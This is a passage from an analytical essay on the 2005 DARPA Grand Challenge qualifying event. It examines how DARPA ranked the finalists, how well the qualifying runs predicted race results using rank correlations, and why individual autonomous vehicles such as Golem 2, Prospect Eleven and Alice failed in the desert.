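| 18 | NaviGATOR (CIMAR) | 2 | 132 | 13 |
| 19 | TerraMax (Oshkosh) | 4 | 193 | 21 |
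| 20 | Desert Rat (Insight Racing) | 2 | 125 | 17 |
| 21 | Xboxx (Mojavaton) | 2 | 145 | 15 |
| 22 | CajunBot (Team CajunBot) | 1 | 96 | 16 |
| 23 | Meteor (MITRE) | 1 | 54 | 21 |

Speed explains this starting order better than the number of gates passed does. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Without TerraMax, which DARPA moved back because of its size and weight, the starting order has a rank correlation of 0.86 with best time and 0.61 with total gates. Spider and Alice each finished three runs and passed 158 gates. Alice cleared one more obstacle, but Spider's three finished runs took 34 minutes in total, compared with 44 for Alice's, and Spider started nine places ahead. Grabowski and colleagues likewise say that Meteor started last because it was the slowest.

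Time also seems to have decided the first two places. Stanley passed three more gates than H1ghlander and cleared two more obstacles, but H1ghlander was about two minutes faster over the four runs. Even if obstacles are ignored, a weighted sum puts H1ghlander first only if each minute counts for more than 1.5 gates. The recorded times omit seconds, so the true threshold could be as low as about 0.5. Weighting time heavily suited a starting order meant to keep the vehicles apart.

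But DARPA did not seed the finalists on speed alone. Princeton's vehicle was the tenth seed by PAVE's account and started ninth. The simplest explanation is that TerraMax had been seeded in the top nine, and the vehicles behind it moved up a place when DARPA sent it back to nineteenth. TerraMax would have been at or near the bottom on best time alone, so its four finishes must have counted for a lot.

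A few starting positions do not fit any formula. Cliff started seven places ahead of CajunBot, but when each vehicle's runs are ranked from worst to best and compared in order, CajunBot did at least as well on every measure in every run. Tommy and Meteor show the same pattern. Cliff may also have had good runs that the compilation leaves out, or the judges may have thought more highly of it.

### The Chief Judge

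The judges had the authority to do that. DARPA's *Rules* for the 2004 race made the Chief Judge, an official appointed by DARPA, "the final authority on all rules". The Chief Judge could change or interpret the rules at any time for reasons of safety, legal compliance, fairness, the goals of the contest or efficient operations. An early draft gave the agency's staff the final decision on all topics and added that "there will be no appeals".

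DARPA also gave the Chief Judge broad authority in later contests. DARPA's *VRC Rules*, for a contest in disaster-response robotics, let the Chief Judge interpret the rules however best met the agency's objectives. DARPA (2026) gives the Chief Judge of its Triage Challenge final authority over "the rules or scoring". The 2005 judge therefore very likely had the same power. An unexpected ranking also could not have broken a scoring formula, since none was published.

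It makes sense to give a judge this freedom, because someone watching the runs can tell a crash from a breakdown, which the counts don't show, and can see whether a vehicle got past an obstacle by steering round it or by luck. A judge can also take repairs into account. Meteor's three failures looked much less worrying once its team had found the faults and the vehicle had completed three runs in the same time.

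Undisclosed weights are also harder to exploit. Without them, NQE teams could not calculate whether saving a minute was worth risking an obstacle, whereas CARLA entrants could work out when to stop driving. The 2004 rules covered this sort of problem by listing, among the reasons for changing a rule, the exclusion of approaches that might win the prize "without demonstrating the desired technical achievement".

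This argument justifies secrecy only until the last run is over. DARPA could have published its weights on 6 October, along with a sentence or two on each of the five teams that had finished a run but missed the final. The main drawback would have been giving entrants in a future contest some idea of how DARPA judged, but it could have changed the weights by then.

Without an explanation from DARPA, outsiders can't check whether it treated similar cases alike. Tommy and TerraMax both hit walls, but only TerraMax advanced to the desert race. H1ghlander started first in that race, although the Associated Press reported that it had rolled over in practice a few weeks earlier after hitting a rock. There may be a sound principle behind all three decisions, since TerraMax was slow, H1ghlander's accident happened outside the event, and both vehicles finished all four required runs. But outsiders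 have to come up with that principle themselves, and they could probably have found another to justify different decisions.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. MITRE is a non-profit that does research for the Defense Department, which includes DARPA, while Team Jefferson was a low-budget side project. There is no sign that this influenced the choice, and three clean runs would be reason enough to admit Meteor, but Team Jefferson had no way to check.

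A military buyer who knew only that a vehicle had reached the final also could not have told which qualities had earned it a place. DARPA told Congress that it had sent the "23 best-performing teams" to the final, but a vehicle could have qualified by being fast, by finishing repeatedly, by improving during the week or by seeming safe enough to follow in a truck. Stanley finished all four of its listed runs and Kat-5 finished one of four, and both became finalists.

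## How well the qualifying runs predicted the race

DARPA wrote in its *Report to Congress* (2006) that performance at the NQE was "highly correlated" with performance in the race, and that this confirmed its method of choosing finalists was valid. It made similar claims for the earlier stages, reporting a "significant correlation" between high video scores and later performance in the desert, and writing that the numerical results of the site visits "correlated well" with both the NQE and the race.

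DARPA gave no correlation coefficient for any of these claims. It also didn't say which teams it had compared, which matters because only 23 teams raced. If it counted the rejected teams as having covered no distance in the race, some correlation would appear automatically, because it had rejected them for their low scores.

DARPA never published its scores for the videos and site visits, so nobody outside the agency can check the claims about them. The teams' own accounts give only a few details. According to PAVE, Princeton's vehicle hit several rubbish bins at its first site visit and became an alternate. It came 19th in the race. Grabowski and colleagues report that MITRE's Meteor avoided five of the six bins at its visit. Meteor came last in the race. The results of both the NQE and the race, however, are public.

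### Gates and race places

The claim is about predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts the outcome the test stands in for. A rank correlation is a reasonable measure of it here because the race distances were very uneven. Five vehicles covered all 132 miles, and 14 of the other 18 stopped before mile 30.

To calculate it, rank the finalists by their total gates over the four listed runs, then take the difference *d* between each vehicle's rank and its place in the race. With *n* vehicles, the coefficient is:

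ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The coefficient can also be negative, down to −1 for exactly opposite orders. The table uses DARPA's official race results and the compilation's gate counts. Three vehicles tied on 158 gates, so they share eighth place.

| Race place | Vehicle | Miles | Total gates | Rank by gates | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stanley | 132 | 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
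| 2 | Sandstorm | 132 | 194 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | H1ghlander | 132 | 197 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Kat-5 | 132 | 79 | 21 | 17 | 289 |
| 5 | TerraMax | 132 | 193 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Dexter | 81 | 134 | 13 | 7 | 49 |
| 7 | Spirit | 66 | 157 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | Cliff | 44 | 65 | 22 | 14 | 196 |
| 9 | Rocky | 39 | 155 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | ION | 29 | 158 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 | Desert Rat | 26 | 125 | 16 | 5 | 25 |
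| 12 | DAD | 26 | 120 | 17 | 5 | 25 |
| 13 | Xboxx | 23 | 145 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | Golem 2 | 22 | 130 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | CajunBot | 17 | 96 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 16 | RASCAL | 16 | 164 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| 17 | NaviGATOR | 14 | 132 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| 18 | Desert Tortoise | 14 | 184 | 5 | 13 | 169 |
| 19 | Prospect Eleven | 10 | 107 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Spider | 9 | 158 | 8 | 12 | 144 |
| 21 | Alice | 8 | 158 | 8 | 13 | 169 |
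| 22 | JackBot | 7 | 108 | 18 | 4 | 16 |
| 23 | Meteor | 1 | 54 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 1,238. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 7,428/12,144, or 0.39.

In a randomly chosen pair of finalists, the one with the higher gate count did better in the race 64 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Shuffling the 23 vehicles at random produces a coefficient this high about once in 30 tries. The gate count therefore probably helped predict the race to some extent, but "highly correlated" is too strong.

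(The distances are less certain than the places. During the race, Popular Science put six stopped vehicles 11 or 12 miles farther along than DARPA's final table does. An offset that regular suggests that the two counted from different points, and it leaves the order of the six almost unchanged.)

### The five vehicles that never failed

Most of the agreement between the qualifying and race results comes from the vehicles that did best in qualifying. Before the race, the Associated Press singled out five vehicles for finishing the qualifying course four times in a row: Stanley, H1ghlander, Sandstorm, TerraMax and Spirit. Four of them completed the desert route, and Spirit got halfway. Of the other 18 finalists, only Kat-5 completed it. If performance in the NQE had been unrelated to performance in the race, a match at least this close would have occurred by chance about once in 370 tries.

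DARPA explained its claim by saying that "the top teams at NQE did well at GCE", GCE being its name for the race. That is true, but the pattern disappears below the top five. Ranking the remaining 18 vehicles afresh gives a sum of squared rank differences of 1,054 and a rank correlation of −0.09. Picking the vehicle that passed more gates as the better performer in the race is now right 47 percent of the time. Grouping the vehicles by the number of runs they finished gives a similar result.

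| Runs finished at the NQE | Vehicles in the race | Completed the race | Median distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 132 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 30.5 |

Vehicles that finished three qualifying runs did worse in the desert than those that finished one. This reversal is probably chance, since randomly shuffling 18 vehicles often gives correlation coefficients of 0.2 in either direction. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest positive link. Runs missing from the data don't explain the reversal. Meteor, NaviGATOR and Prospect Eleven each had three good runs by their own teams' accounts, but moving them into the three-run group lowers its median distance to 14 miles.

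Completing every run at the NQE was thus a good sign, while failing one seemed about as bad a sign as failing three. A single excellent run was a poor predictor of the race result. Stanley, H1ghlander, Golem 2, Spider and Prospect Eleven each had a run in which they passed all 50 gates and all five obstacles. Stanley and H1ghlander completed the race, but Golem 2 stopped at 22 miles, Spider at 9 and Prospect Eleven at 10. Kat-5 and TerraMax completed it without having had such a run.

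### The largest misses

Kat-5, the Gray Team's vehicle, ranked 21st of the 23 finalists by gates passed in qualifying and finished only one qualifying run. But it came fourth in the race, 37 minutes behind Stanley. Cliff, which ranked 22nd by gates, reached mile 44, farther than 15 other finalists.

Other vehicles did worse in the race than their qualifying runs suggested. Desert Tortoise, from the team IVST, passed 184 gates in qualifying and had the fastest listed time, but stopped at 14 miles in the race. Caltech's Alice and Cornell's Spider passed 158 gates each and stopped at 8 and 9 miles. On 1 October, when 33 teams had results, Spider was second to Stanley in the standings that Rossum's Children posted.

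These five vehicles and RASCAL account for 86 percent of the sum of squares. With so few vehicles, one odd result changes the coefficient a lot. For example, leaving out Kat-5 alone raises it from 0.39 to 0.49.

For DARPA, excluding a vehicle that could finish the race was a worse error than admitting one that would fail. If it had required two finished runs, it would have excluded Kat-5, one of only four vehicles that finished within the ten-hour limit. Admitting Desert Tortoise took up little more than a place on the start line and a crew to follow it. For someone using a trial to approve vehicles for unsupervised use, passing a vehicle that later fails is the worse error, because the failure could be dangerous.

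### DARPA's own ranking

DARPA looked at more than gates, so a fairer test of its method uses the starting order, which was DARPA's own ranking. The table compares that order and three simpler rankings with the places in the race.

| Ranking from the NQE | All 23 finalists | Without TerraMax | Without the five that finished every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gates | 0.39 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Number of finished runs | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
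| DARPA's starting order | 0.36 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| Best time | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

DARPA had moved TerraMax back, probably from a place in the top nine. Restoring it to any of those places raises the coefficient for DARPA's order to between 0.44 and 0.49. That is still moderate, and it is the strongest support the public record allows for the agency's claim.

DARPA's starting order predicted the race somewhat better than the gate count did, partly because it ranked Kat-5 and Cliff higher, at 16th and 15th. It also introduced new errors. JackBot started 11th but stopped at 7 miles, and Prospect Eleven started 9th but stopped at 10. Among the 18 vehicles that had failed at least one run, DARPA's order predicted the race no better than a random order would.

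A vehicle's best qualifying time predicted almost nothing about its race result, even though DARPA's order followed those times closely. Any predictive value in the order therefore probably came from other things officials considered, such as repeated finishes. Most vehicles failed to finish the race, so speed mattered much less than the ability to complete the course.

Part of the correlation may also come from the starting order, because the vehicles that DARPA ranked low started later and faced harder conditions. H1ghlander left at 6:40 in the morning, while TerraMax left at 9:21 and ran out of daylight. The wind strengthened during the morning, and Grabowski and colleagues describe a steady breeze with gusts by the time Meteor started last. Dust then triggered Meteor's sensors.

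### The vehicles that never raced

All these coefficients exclude the 20 vehicles DARPA rejected. Over the four listed runs, the finalists passed an average of 140 gates and the rejected vehicles 43. Two of the rejected vehicles never passed a gate. If all 43 vehicles had raced, most of the weak ones would surely have stopped early, and the correlation would have been higher. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Once a test has removed the low scorers, the remaining scores are closer together and luck has more influence on their order.

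A standard correction estimates what the full field would have shown. It uses *u*, the ratio of the spread of scores in the full field to the spread among those selected:

corrected *r* = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

The standard deviation of total gates was about 61 for all 43 vehicles and 41 for the finalists, so their ratio, *u*, is about 1.49. The correction raises the correlation from 0.39 to about 0.53. This figure is rough because the formula assumes that race performance rises steadily with gates, but the results look more like a step between the top five and everyone else.

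DARPA may have had something like this in mind. The NQE could almost certainly separate vehicles that couldn't leave the start from vehicles that could drive, and an organiser with 25 places needs to do that. But the corrected figure is stronger because of these easy cases, so it doesn't mean the NQE was any better at separating one finalist from another.

The race also could not show whether DARPA was wrong to reject a vehicle, because rejected vehicles did not run in it. DARPA selected four vehicles with only one listed finish, and one of them, Kat-5, completed the race. It rejected five others with the same record, and one of those might have completed it too.

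### One race each

Each vehicle raced only once, so its place reflects luck as well as quality. ENSCO's Dexter started tenth, about 45 minutes after H1ghlander, and was catching up so quickly that Popular Science wrote that it might beat the leaders' time. A tyre then burst, and Dexter placed sixth, having covered 81 miles.

Princeton's 19th place came from a bug that its team later fixed by changing one line of code in three places. According to PAVE, the team then took its vehicle, Prospect Eleven, back to the desert, where it drove most of the race route by itself and came down Beer Bottle Pass at night. This drive was easier than the race in some ways, because there was no race clock and people steered the vehicle around mud and ruts that had not been there in October. Still, a second race a month later would probably have produced a very different order.

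Luck in the race results weakens their correlation with any test, however good. If two runnings of the race would have produced results with a correlation of 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.39 between gates and race results would correspond to 0.39/√0.5, or about 0.55, between gates and a vehicle's long-run performance. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since DARPA never repeated the race.

This is a fair defence of the NQE as a measure of engineering quality, but it is less help to someone who has to decide whether a vehicle should go out next week. That person needs a forecast that includes failures from burst tyres and undiscovered bugs.

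### Repairs between runs

Teams at the NQE often changed their vehicles between runs, so adding up four runs often meant combining measurements of different versions of a vehicle. Mason and colleagues, for example, describe what they changed on Golem 2 after each of its two crashes.

After the crash at the first gate, the team replayed the truck's data logs and simulated possible fixes. It corrected the laser scanner's calibration and extended the software's route corridor back to the start chute. It also improved how the truck slowed for obstacles and changed the software so that only stops ordered by officials could be permanent. After two good runs, a fault in the path planner caused the second crash. The team then added further checks on planned paths, and repaired and strengthened the steering actuator.

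Golem 2's total of 130 gates therefore combines results from at least two versions of the truck, one that failed immediately and one that drove very well until it crashed. A third version went to the desert without ever having made a scored run. The planner's fault had probably been present during the two good runs without causing trouble.

Some changes adapted a vehicle only to the qualifying course in Fontana. In *Team CIMAR's NaviGATOR*, Crane describes five runs by the University of Florida's entry. It finished the first, hitting three cones and brushing the tank trap. The team then raised its speed on the fast section from 16 to 20 mph and made it treat obstacles as larger than they were. On the second run, it began to swerve from side to side on the asphalt and had to stop, because the team had done all its high-speed testing off-road. The team went back to the old settings. On the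 third run, the vehicle scraped a concrete wall and broke its steering linkage, so the team moved the planned path 12 inches away from that wall, which helped there but couldn't have helped in the desert. The vehicle then finished the last two runs.

The few accounts that give the order of the runs don't support the idea that a vehicle's last runs, made after its repairs, predicted the race better than its total. Meteor finished its last three qualifying runs but stopped 1 mile into the race. Prospect Eleven stopped at 10 miles after an almost perfect last run, and NaviGATOR stopped at 14 miles after finishing its last two. Golem 2 crashed on its last qualifying run but went farther in the race than the other three.

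How a run failed could be more informative than its score. On the morning of the race, the Florida team spent most of its two hours with the route file choosing speeds for each section. Crane reports that the team again set the speed too high for pavement, and NaviGATOR began to swerve on a paved stretch as it had at the speedway. The published results had recorded the swerving at the speedway only as an unfinished run.

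## Why vehicles that passed the track failed in the desert

Eighteen of the 23 finalists stopped before the end of the desert route, although all of them had finished the NQE course at least once. These were failures of *transfer*, the degree to which a test result holds in conditions that were not part of the test. The NQE course was short, the vehicles drove it repeatedly, and a complete run rarely took more than half an hour.

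*The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge* (Buehler, Iagnemma and Singh, 2007), a collection of the teams' technical papers, gives a cause for every stop, though several causes are only a team's best guess.

| Vehicle | Miles | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Dexter | 81 | Tyre burst after a network failure sent the vehicle off course |
| Spirit | 66 | Mechanical failure, then stuck on a rock |
| Cliff | 44 | Engine stalled when it slowed to an idle |
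| Rocky | 39 | Generator shut down, probably because of a false low-oil reading |
| ION | 29 | Officials ended its run during a slow gear change |
| Desert Rat | 26 | Heading sensor failed; low sun later blinded other sensors |
| DAD | 26 | Scanner mount broke and cut power to the navigation system |
| Xboxx | 23 | Throttle motor failed; vehicle stalled on a hill |
| Golem 2 | 22 | Computer ran out of memory |
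| CajunBot | 17 | Brake motor burned out during a long pause |
| RASCAL | 16 | Computer lost contact with its sensors |
| Desert Tortoise | 14 | Left the road at a junction, then lost track of its position |
| NaviGATOR | 14 | Position error of about 6 metres |
| Prospect Eleven | 10 | Software slowed down until steering failed |
| Spider | 9 | Swerved to avoid a wall that did not exist |
| Alice | 8 | Position error after losing the satellite signal |
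| JackBot | 7 | Steering sensor came loose |
| Meteor | 1 | Treated dust clouds as obstacles |

Seven vehicles stopped within 22 miles, mainly because of software faults, false obstacles or position errors. Most of those that got farther had an equipment failure. A team could therefore have found many of the software problems on a practice drive of about an hour, if the drive included the conditions that triggered them. For several vehicles, the NQE did not include those conditions.

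### Distance over new ground

Golem 2's perfect run at the NQE took 12 minutes 19 seconds. In the race it reached 47 mph and covered 22 miles in just under an hour before its control program crashed.

Mason and colleagues, who built the truck, traced the crash to the way the program reserved memory. When it started, it set aside large blocks for obstacles, planned paths and a history of sensor readings, and together these were too big. The mistake had no effect until the history filled up. (The truck's laptop ran Linux, which normally lets a program reserve more memory than the machine has and supplies it only as the program writes to it. That would explain why the program started without complaint.)

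The program stored its sensor readings in a large grid, with each cell standing for a patch of ground. It began using a new cell when the truck's lasers scanned new ground. Later laps of a track reused the cells from the first lap, so a hundred laps of the NQE course would have taken up little more of the grid than one. In the desert, every mile was new ground, so the stored data kept growing.

Before the race, Golem 2 had driven itself for about 10 miles at a stretch, but never as far as 22. Mason and colleagues think an endurance trial around a track would probably have missed the bug. According to Buehler and colleagues, the truck had already made longer endurance runs on a track, where its sensors had less to record, and the bug had not appeared.

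The failure depended on the area of distinct ground the vehicle had scanned since the program started, so the team could not have foreseen it from hours or miles, the usual measures of how thoroughly a vehicle has been tested. Four complete NQE runs totaled ten miles of driving but covered the same 2.5 miles of ground each time.

### The number of objects along the way

Prospect Eleven, Princeton University's pickup truck, also had a memory fault, but this one depended on how many objects the vehicle detected. Team member Bryan Cattle explained it in *If Only We'd Used ANTS Profiler Earlier*, a piece for a software vendor's showcase.

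The software kept a list of every obstacle its cameras detected. As the truck moved, the software updated each obstacle's position relative to the truck, and once an obstacle was ten feet behind, removed it from the list. The team had written the program in C#, a language that automatically frees the memory an object uses when no part of the program still refers to it. But each obstacle was also subscribed to notifications from another part of the program, and the team had not cancelled these subscriptions. That part of the program therefore still referred to every obstacle, which kept them all in memory, and the computer went on updating the positions of thousands of bushes the truck had already passed.

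The steering program normally ran 16 to 20 times a second. By the end, according to Buehler and colleagues, it was running about once every 3.3 seconds. Parts of the race corridor were only 3 metres wide, and at its average speed of about 21 mph the truck would have travelled some 30 metres between steering corrections, compared with about half a metre when the software was working properly.

The team knew about the symptom before the race. In tests, the computer slowed down after 40 minutes to an hour, and the truck eventually stopped responding. Members had read the code line by line without finding the cause. The night before the race, they decided to work around it by stopping the truck after 40 minutes and restarting the computer.

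The computers failed after 28 minutes. The desert had far more scrub and tumbleweed than the team's test sites, so the software's list of obstacles grew faster. If the software failed at about the same list length each time, the list grew between 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast as in the tests. The team had noticed the problem as a limit on running time, so it set its safety margin in minutes, and that margin gave much less protection where the list grew faster.

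None of this was visible at the NQE. Prospect Eleven's best run there took about 12 minutes, well under half the time the fault needed to appear even in the desert. An hour of laps would probably have exposed it, because the software would have stored the same cones and hay bales again on every lap. Golem 2 had a rather similar fault, also involving records that grew during a drive, but an endurance test on a track would not have exposed it.

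Two weeks after the race, the team ran a program that measures how other software uses memory. Cattle writes that it revealed the growing list within minutes. His estimate that the search would otherwise have taken weeks deserves some caution, because he was writing an endorsement of the program. The repair held up over the next three days, as the truck drove 300 miles through the Mojave.

### Dust and reflective markers

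MITRE's Meteor stopped after 1.1 miles, less than thirty metres from an open dry lake bed. Its lasers registered dust clouds as solid objects. Grabowski and colleagues had seen this in desert tests but had reason not to worry much, because the vehicle stopped only until the cloud blew away and the obstacle disappeared from the map. They had also checked whether dust settling on the sensors would degrade them, and found that they could ignore it.

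The wind had risen by the time Meteor started the race, and both Meteor and the DARPA truck behind it raised more dust. Dust clouds triggered the vehicle's front-protection program 10 to 20 times in about a mile, and each time the program turned Meteor away from the cloud before stopping it. Because the road was curving left, the clouds seemed to come from the right, and the repeated swerves moved Meteor towards the outside edge. Eventually it was among tall weeds and shrubs, which the lasers could not distinguish from rocks, so the software found no way forward.

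Meteor failed because it met many dust clouds in succession on a bend with vegetation beside it. A single cloud would have delayed it by a few seconds. The NQE also had dust storms on its opening day, but Meteor's run that day ended at the first gates for a different reason. Its three successful runs came later and were no evidence of how it would cope with a windy morning. All but ten days of the team's ten months of testing took place in a parking lot.

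Reflective road markers caused a similar but less serious problem for Golem 2. On a paved bridge, its lasers registered the raised reflective dots along the middle of the road as obstacles that disappeared as the truck got closer. The truck wove from side to side across the bridge, alarming the DARPA observers behind it. It straightened out when it was back on dirt and drove on at more than 30 mph.

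The same fault had probably caused the truck's phantom obstacles at the edges of the racetrack during the NQE. The software missed no real obstacle or cone there, and the false obstacles appeared about 30 metres ahead on average and vanished at about 20. The truck crossed those markings quickly and only hesitated, and it still set one of the fastest times of the event. On the bridge, the markers ran along the truck's path, so new false obstacles kept appearing. The good score at the NQE had hidden a fault that could become dangerous where the same kind of marking was arranged differently.

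### Alice and the power lines

Caltech's Alice, a converted Ford van, had got through the tunnel at the NQE, so it seemed prepared for losing the satellite signal. Eight miles into the race, it lost the signal near power lines and then drove into concrete barriers. *Case Study* (Murray, 2006), a Caltech lecture on the vehicle, explains how this happened.

When the signal dropped out, Alice's software detected the problem and stopped the van until its position estimate could settle. The receiver then picked up the signal again, but with very high error estimates. Software of this kind combines satellite readings with measurements of the vehicle's own motion and gives less weight to readings that are likely to be wrong, so Alice's position estimate moved only slowly towards the new readings. The software treated this slow movement as a sign that the estimate had settled, and started driving.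 The estimate was still wrong, so the corridor the van was following led straight to the barriers.

Alice might have detected the barriers in time if its mid-range laser units had been working, but they had failed early in the race. The van was left with one unit scanning the ground about 35 metres ahead and another scanning about 3 metres ahead. Stewart, the student who developed Alice's fault-handling program, writes in *The Grand Challenge* that the van tried to restore the failed hardware but could not.

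The tunnel tested whether a vehicle could drive a hundred feet without GPS. It did not reproduce a poor signal as reception returned, or a poor signal combined with failed lasers and nearby barriers. The NQE mostly tested abilities one at a time, while the race could present several problems at once. Alice had driven hundreds of miles in the desert in the preceding weeks, so lack of practice on real terrain does not fully explain its failure.

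Stewart calls the position error a "freak error", which seems too generous. Before the race, the Golem team had noticed that satellite readings often jumped near power lines and took more than two seconds to recover. It wrote a rule that made the software largely disregard the satellite readings after a jump until they agreed closely with its own estimate again. Alice's software apparently relied on how much the estimate was still changing, which is a weaker check because an estimate can be nearly stable but far from correct. It is hard to say whether the Golem rule would have saved Alice, but the hazard was known, and a course with a power line across it could have tested for it.

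Position errors also contributed to the stops of NaviGATOR, Spider and Desert Tortoise. Desert Tortoise's stop also had several causes. Just past mile 12, the route turned left from a clear road about 25 feet wide onto a partly hidden one about 10 feet wide. A road-following program that the team had accidentally left on interrupted the turn for a fifth of a second, and at the same time a false obstacle blocked the correct path. The vehicle drove across very rough ground at 10 to 15 mph and returned to the course, but then began to behave erratically. The team later found a loose connector. None of the descriptions of the NQE course includes a junction like this one.

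### Pauses and observers

DARPA's supervision of the race created conditions of its own. CajunBot, a six-wheeled vehicle from Louisiana, had to stand still for about fifty minutes after a pause order, and its brake motor burned out. The motor presumably had to keep working to hold the brake on. CajunBot's only finished run in the published NQE results took 16 minutes from start to finish, and a safety check that confirms a vehicle stops on command doesn't show how long it can stay stopped. (TerraMax, which stood overnight during the race, had no such trouble.)

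In the 2004 race, officials paused Team DAD's vehicle at mile 6 so that a recovery truck could get past, according to DARPA's account, reproduced by Overbot. When the pause ended, the vehicle was stuck on a football-sized rock. It may have stopped at a spot it would have rolled through at speed.

Cornell's Spider is a less certain case. During the NQE, Tom's Hardware's *DARPA Grand Challenge update #3* described it as one of the best performers. Nine miles into the race, it turned sharply at a bridge and hit the side. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported that the satellite receiver changed modes as Spider approached the bridge, that the vehicle's estimate of its own height was off by six feet, and that it swerved to avoid what it detected as a wall. The newspaper also reported that the DARPA chase car sent a stop order, but left unclear whether this helped cause the swerve or was a response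 to it.

Spider's mapping method helps explain the imaginary wall. A chapter in the collection by Buehler and colleagues describes how the software merged laser readings into a map of ground heights in fixed coordinates, after which it could discard the readings. The designers considered position errors of under 0.2 metres typical. A sudden six-foot error, about nine times that, would have placed newly scanned ground six feet higher or lower on the map than the ground next to it, and the step between them would have looked like a wall.

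Buehler and colleagues blame Spider's failure mostly on an error in its estimate of its pitch, its tilt forwards or backwards. One of its lasers met the ground about 20 metres ahead, and at that distance an error of one degree shifts the apparent height of the ground by about 35 centimetres. Golem 2's builders avoided this weakness by comparing laser readings taken within a fraction of a second of each other, instead of keeping a long-term map of heights. The NQE could not show which design was safer, because Spider and Golem 2 each made a perfect run there.

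Spider could not free itself from the concrete because the team had not programmed it to reverse. The team's testing methods may have made that omission easy to overlook. A driver sat in the vehicle during practice and took control "as soon as the AI did something stupid", a team member told The Cornell Daily Sun. That was sensible, but it ended each test at the first mistake, before anyone could see what the vehicle would do next. Practice runs were also usually slower than 10 mph, about half the speed of the race.

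Officials could also end the run of a vehicle that still worked. They ended the race of ION, from Team Desert Buckeyes, at 29 miles, when it was in the middle of the road and could still drive. ION changed gear slowly, and its team suspects that officials thought it had stopped for good. The results don't distinguish this ending from that of a vehicle with a burned-out motor.

### Damage that nobody had found

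Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander finished third, about 20 minutes behind Stanley, and a hardware fault may have kept it from winning. Its team expected it to win by half an hour, but five hours into the race it was running below its planned pace. In the university's report on the race, Watzman quotes the team's leader, William Whittaker, as saying that its navigation was fine but that it "limped in the climb".

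The likely cause of H1ghlander's failure emerged in 2017, at a reunion at Carnegie Mellon. 4brad's blog post *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* explains that the vehicle had two small electronic controllers for its fuel injection, and that pressing on one made the engine lose power or stop. The damage may have occurred when the vehicle rolled over in practice.

Before the NQE, H1ghlander had driven itself over 1,000 miles on very rough ground in Nevada, including runs of more than 170 miles, which is longer than the race. But miles driven before the rollover were evidence about an undamaged vehicle. The four NQE runs came after the rollover, and H1ghlander finished each in about ten minutes with no recorded sign of engine trouble. An intermittent fault can easily go unnoticed in a run that short, especially on a course without a long climb.

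Ordinary wear and vibration probably account for several other stops. DAD's scanner mount broke, JackBot's steering sensor came loose and Xboxx's throttle motor failed. The NQE course had rumble strips and some rough patches, but even a vehicle that finished all four scored runs spent barely an hour on it, unless it was as slow as TerraMax.

### When a failure endangers people

Xboxx placed 13th, at 23 miles, and Golem 2 placed 14th, at 22 miles. When Xboxx's throttle motor failed, the vehicle slowed to 3 mph and stalled on a hill. Golem 2 left the course at high speed with no working computer and crashed through vegetation for more than half a mile.

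The E-stop's pause command could not stop the truck because the truck's own software had to carry it out, and no software was running. The DARPA observers following the truck could still have disabled it, but they waited in case it recovered. The run ended only when the rough ground shook connectors out of the fuse box and the engine died.

The observers' hesitation is understandable. According to Mason and colleagues, the truck had impressed them so much once it reached the desert that they thought it might win, and disabling it would have ended its race. But a vehicle moving at 30 mph covers half a mile in a minute. The disable mode existed for vehicles that did not respond to a normal stop, so the observers had good grounds to use it. If they had been instructed to disable any vehicle that failed to obey a pause within a few seconds, they would not have had to decide for themselves.

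The design of the pause command was at least as much of a problem, because the command depended on the same computer that was driving. If that computer failed and the vehicle urgently needed to stop, the pause command could not stop it. The NQE inspection tested the E-stop on vehicles whose software was running normally. To expose this weakness, an inspector would have had to shut down the control program while the vehicle was moving and see whether it stopped by itself.

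Prospect Eleven could also have run out of control during the race. Cattle writes that in tests the truck usually stopped responding with the accelerator down, then drove off into the bush until the team cut the power. The team entered the race knowing about this fault but not its cause, and relied on a timer to prevent it. During the race, DARPA disabled the truck when its steering became unstable. Nothing in the published record suggests that DARPA had asked teams to disclose known faults. That information might have been more useful than any of the scores to the crews following in trucks.

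Alice's failure put people at more immediate risk because it went over the barrier toward the press. Measured by mileage alone, Alice fell 124 miles short, slightly worse than Spider, which ended its run stuck against a wall.

The NQE's three measures could not have shown any of this. To assess the danger, DARPA would have had to record, after something went wrong, how fast each vehicle was going, how far it travelled, whether it obeyed a stop command, and what it was heading towards.

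The 4brad post argues that designers should expect every part to fail and test how the rest of the system responds. In its example, a car normally has one incident per million miles, and losing a sensor raises the rate to one per 10,000 miles. Driving a quarter of a mile to a safe stopping place then carries as much risk as 25 miles of normal driving, which people accept every day. The calculation only applies if the car detects the fault and can still steer and brake. Golem 2 could do none of these things once its only control computer had crashed.

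### What a different qualifying course would have caught

A longer NQE would have helped with some of these faults but not others. The table gives a rough judgement for each fault and a direct test that might have found it more cheaply.

| Vehicle | An hour of laps on the NQE course | 25 miles of new desert | A direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect Eleven | Probably | Very likely | Measure memory use during a drive |
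| Golem 2 | No | Very likely | Simulate a route of race length |
| Meteor | Unlikely | Only in wind and dust | Drive through repeated dust clouds |
| Alice | Unlikely | Only near power lines or a similar hazard | Degrade the satellite signal with some lasers off |
| Spider | Unlikely | Possibly, at a bridge | Introduce a sudden error in height or pitch |
| CajunBot | No | Only with a long pause | Hold the brake on for an hour |
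| H1ghlander | Possibly | Possibly, on a long climb | Inspect and shake the engine controls after the rollover |

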